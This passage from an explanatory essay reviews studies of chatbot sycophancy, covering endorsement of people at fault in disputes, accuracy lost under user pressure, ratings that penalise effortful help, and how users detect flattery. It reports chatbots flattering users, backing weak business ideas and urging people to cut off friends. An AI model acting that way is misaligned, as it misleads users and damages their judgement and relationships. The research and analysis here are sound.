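Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that took one of those approaches. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement on seven-point scales:

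| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, stated author varied | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People who read endorsing replies also wrote less conciliatory letters to the other person. Half apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read disapproving replies. Yet in the first and third experiments, participants trusted the endorsing AI more and were more willing to use it again. An operator who collected only ratings would have seen them improve modestly and missed the effects on the dispute.

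A warm tone made no clear difference to people's beliefs or their willingness to make amends. Neither did telling them that a person had written the reply, although that raised its rated quality by 0.64 points. So in these disputes, the endorsement seems to have mattered much more than the warmth of the reply. Making a flattering chatbot sound more neutral would probably leave most of the problem in place.

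It is less certain how much of the difference amounts to harm. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral reply, because readers tended to take attempts at neutrality as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, the chatbot heard only one side, and according to the 2025 preprint, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Harm is easier to argue in the imagined disputes, where a crowd of outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong.

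The researchers also measured intentions right after the advice, so the results don't show whether people later made up. But the change in people's judgement was large for a single conversation, and they could not reliably report it themselves, since they often described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

### A more accurate chatbot with lower ratings

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared several degrees of agreeableness, including a model's default behaviour. They gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three sets of instructions or none at all. In automated tests, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version of the chatbot and rated it on five-point scales:

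| Instructions to the chatbot | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with accuracy first | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| None | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

An operator who chose by ratings would have rejected the most reliable version. Participants also did not rate the default chatbot clearly higher than one that ended up wrong more than 90% of the time under pressure. The study detected no increase in ratings from extra flattery, although with about 50 people in each group it could have missed small differences.

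This study didn't test whether people prefer false answers to true ones, because the discussions were about opinions and the accuracy tests involved no human readers. The instructions changed both the chatbot's manner and its willingness to agree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether the accurate version lost points for sounding blunt or for disagreeing. Better wording might recover the points without reducing accuracy if bluntness was the reason, but it wouldn't if people simply disliked disagreement.

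They also had 198 other people draft two emails and revise them with the chatbot's feedback. People who got accuracy-first feedback added more words, but an AI grader found no clear difference in the quality of the final emails. These were short tasks, and some of the benefit of candid feedback may appear only when a person is seriously mistaken about something.

### Help that takes more effort

People can also rate help poorly because it makes them work, even when it doesn't contradict or criticise them. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) studied 297 workers who wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half used an assistant that made them specify their goals and divide up the task before it produced a draft. Everyone used an ordinary assistant for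 the second.

The workers who had to plan wrote better briefs, both the first time and the second. An AI grader scored their first briefs only 0.09 points higher than the other group's, and their second briefs 0.07 points higher. People who rated a sample of 107 briefs found larger differences, of 0.44 and 0.43 points. Three days later, 65% of the planning group could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, though only 159 people completed the recall test for both briefs.

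Even so, the planning group rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful. They also felt less in control and reported a heavier mental load while using it. Their rating was reasonable. The assistant did take more effort to use, and each worker saw only one version of it on the first task, so nobody could compare the brief they wrote with the one they would otherwise have written. They also gave the rating before the benefits for the second brief and for memory appeared.

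Messages to patients can involve the same trade-off. Suppose a hospital's system responds to the potassium question by first asking, "Which medicines do you take?" The patient may rate that message below an immediate reassurance because she has to find her tablets and write back, even though her reply would reveal that she takes lisinopril.

### How people notice flattery

Some users do recognise sycophancy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. The easiest sign to spot was lavish praise at the start of an answer. Users also tested for sycophancy by asking another model the same question, rewording the question to see whether the answer changed, or asking about something they already knew. One person building a start-up gave the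 chatbot deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all.

Many users then told the chatbot to be more critical or gave it a sterner persona. These tactics are sensible for someone with a long-running chat and time to experiment. A patient who receives one message from a hospital has no second version to compare it with, and she asked the question because she didn't know the answer. The researchers also searched for words related to sycophancy, so their data mostly describe people who had noticed the flattery, since those who took it for an honest opinion had no reason to post about it.

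Some users didn't want sycophancy removed. Some who were isolated, or dealing with trauma or mental illness, looked for affirmation and said it helped them. Noshin and colleagues conclude that trying to eliminate sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as sycophancy. Telling a grieving person that their grief makes sense is affirming, but it isn't sycophantic unless the situation calls for correction. Other users in the same forum described chatbots that encouraged people to cut off friends who were trying to help, which is much harder to defend.

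### When liking and benefit go together

An operator could reply, with some justification, that these are special cases and that people mostly like messages that are good for them. Feeling heard is itself a benefit when someone wants comfort after a bad day. Approval can also track accuracy, as it did to some extent for Community Notes. People can usually tell when an appointment reminder is rude or confusing.

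The researchers also picked situations in which a conflict was likely. For example, Cheng and colleagues chose disputes in which the reader was at fault, so we can't tell from their results how often the same problem arises with ordinary messages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited preference data and found only a weak overall preference for unwarranted agreement.

What readers like differs from what benefits them in narrower circumstances. The correct answer may be unwelcome, as when someone ought to apologise. The reader may be unable to see the fault, such as a missing medicine. Or the help may take effort now and bring benefits only after the rating, as it did for the workers who had to plan their briefs.

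These cases can decide which version an operator adopts even if they are rare. Suppose a hospital compares two prompts that produce equally good replies for 95 of every 100 patients. The other five hold a false belief about their results. The first prompt corrects them and earns an average rating of 3.5, while the second agrees with them and earns 4.5. Ratings and benefit could still be closely related across all the patients, but the second prompt's overall average would be 0.05 points higher, entirely because of its five worst replies.

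If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the hospital would need roughly 6,300 ratings per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting that lead. A small clinic would probably see no difference and might choose a prompt for other reasons. A company with millions of users would easily detect the lead and, if it relied only on ratings, would choose the prompt that produces more agreement with people's mistakes.
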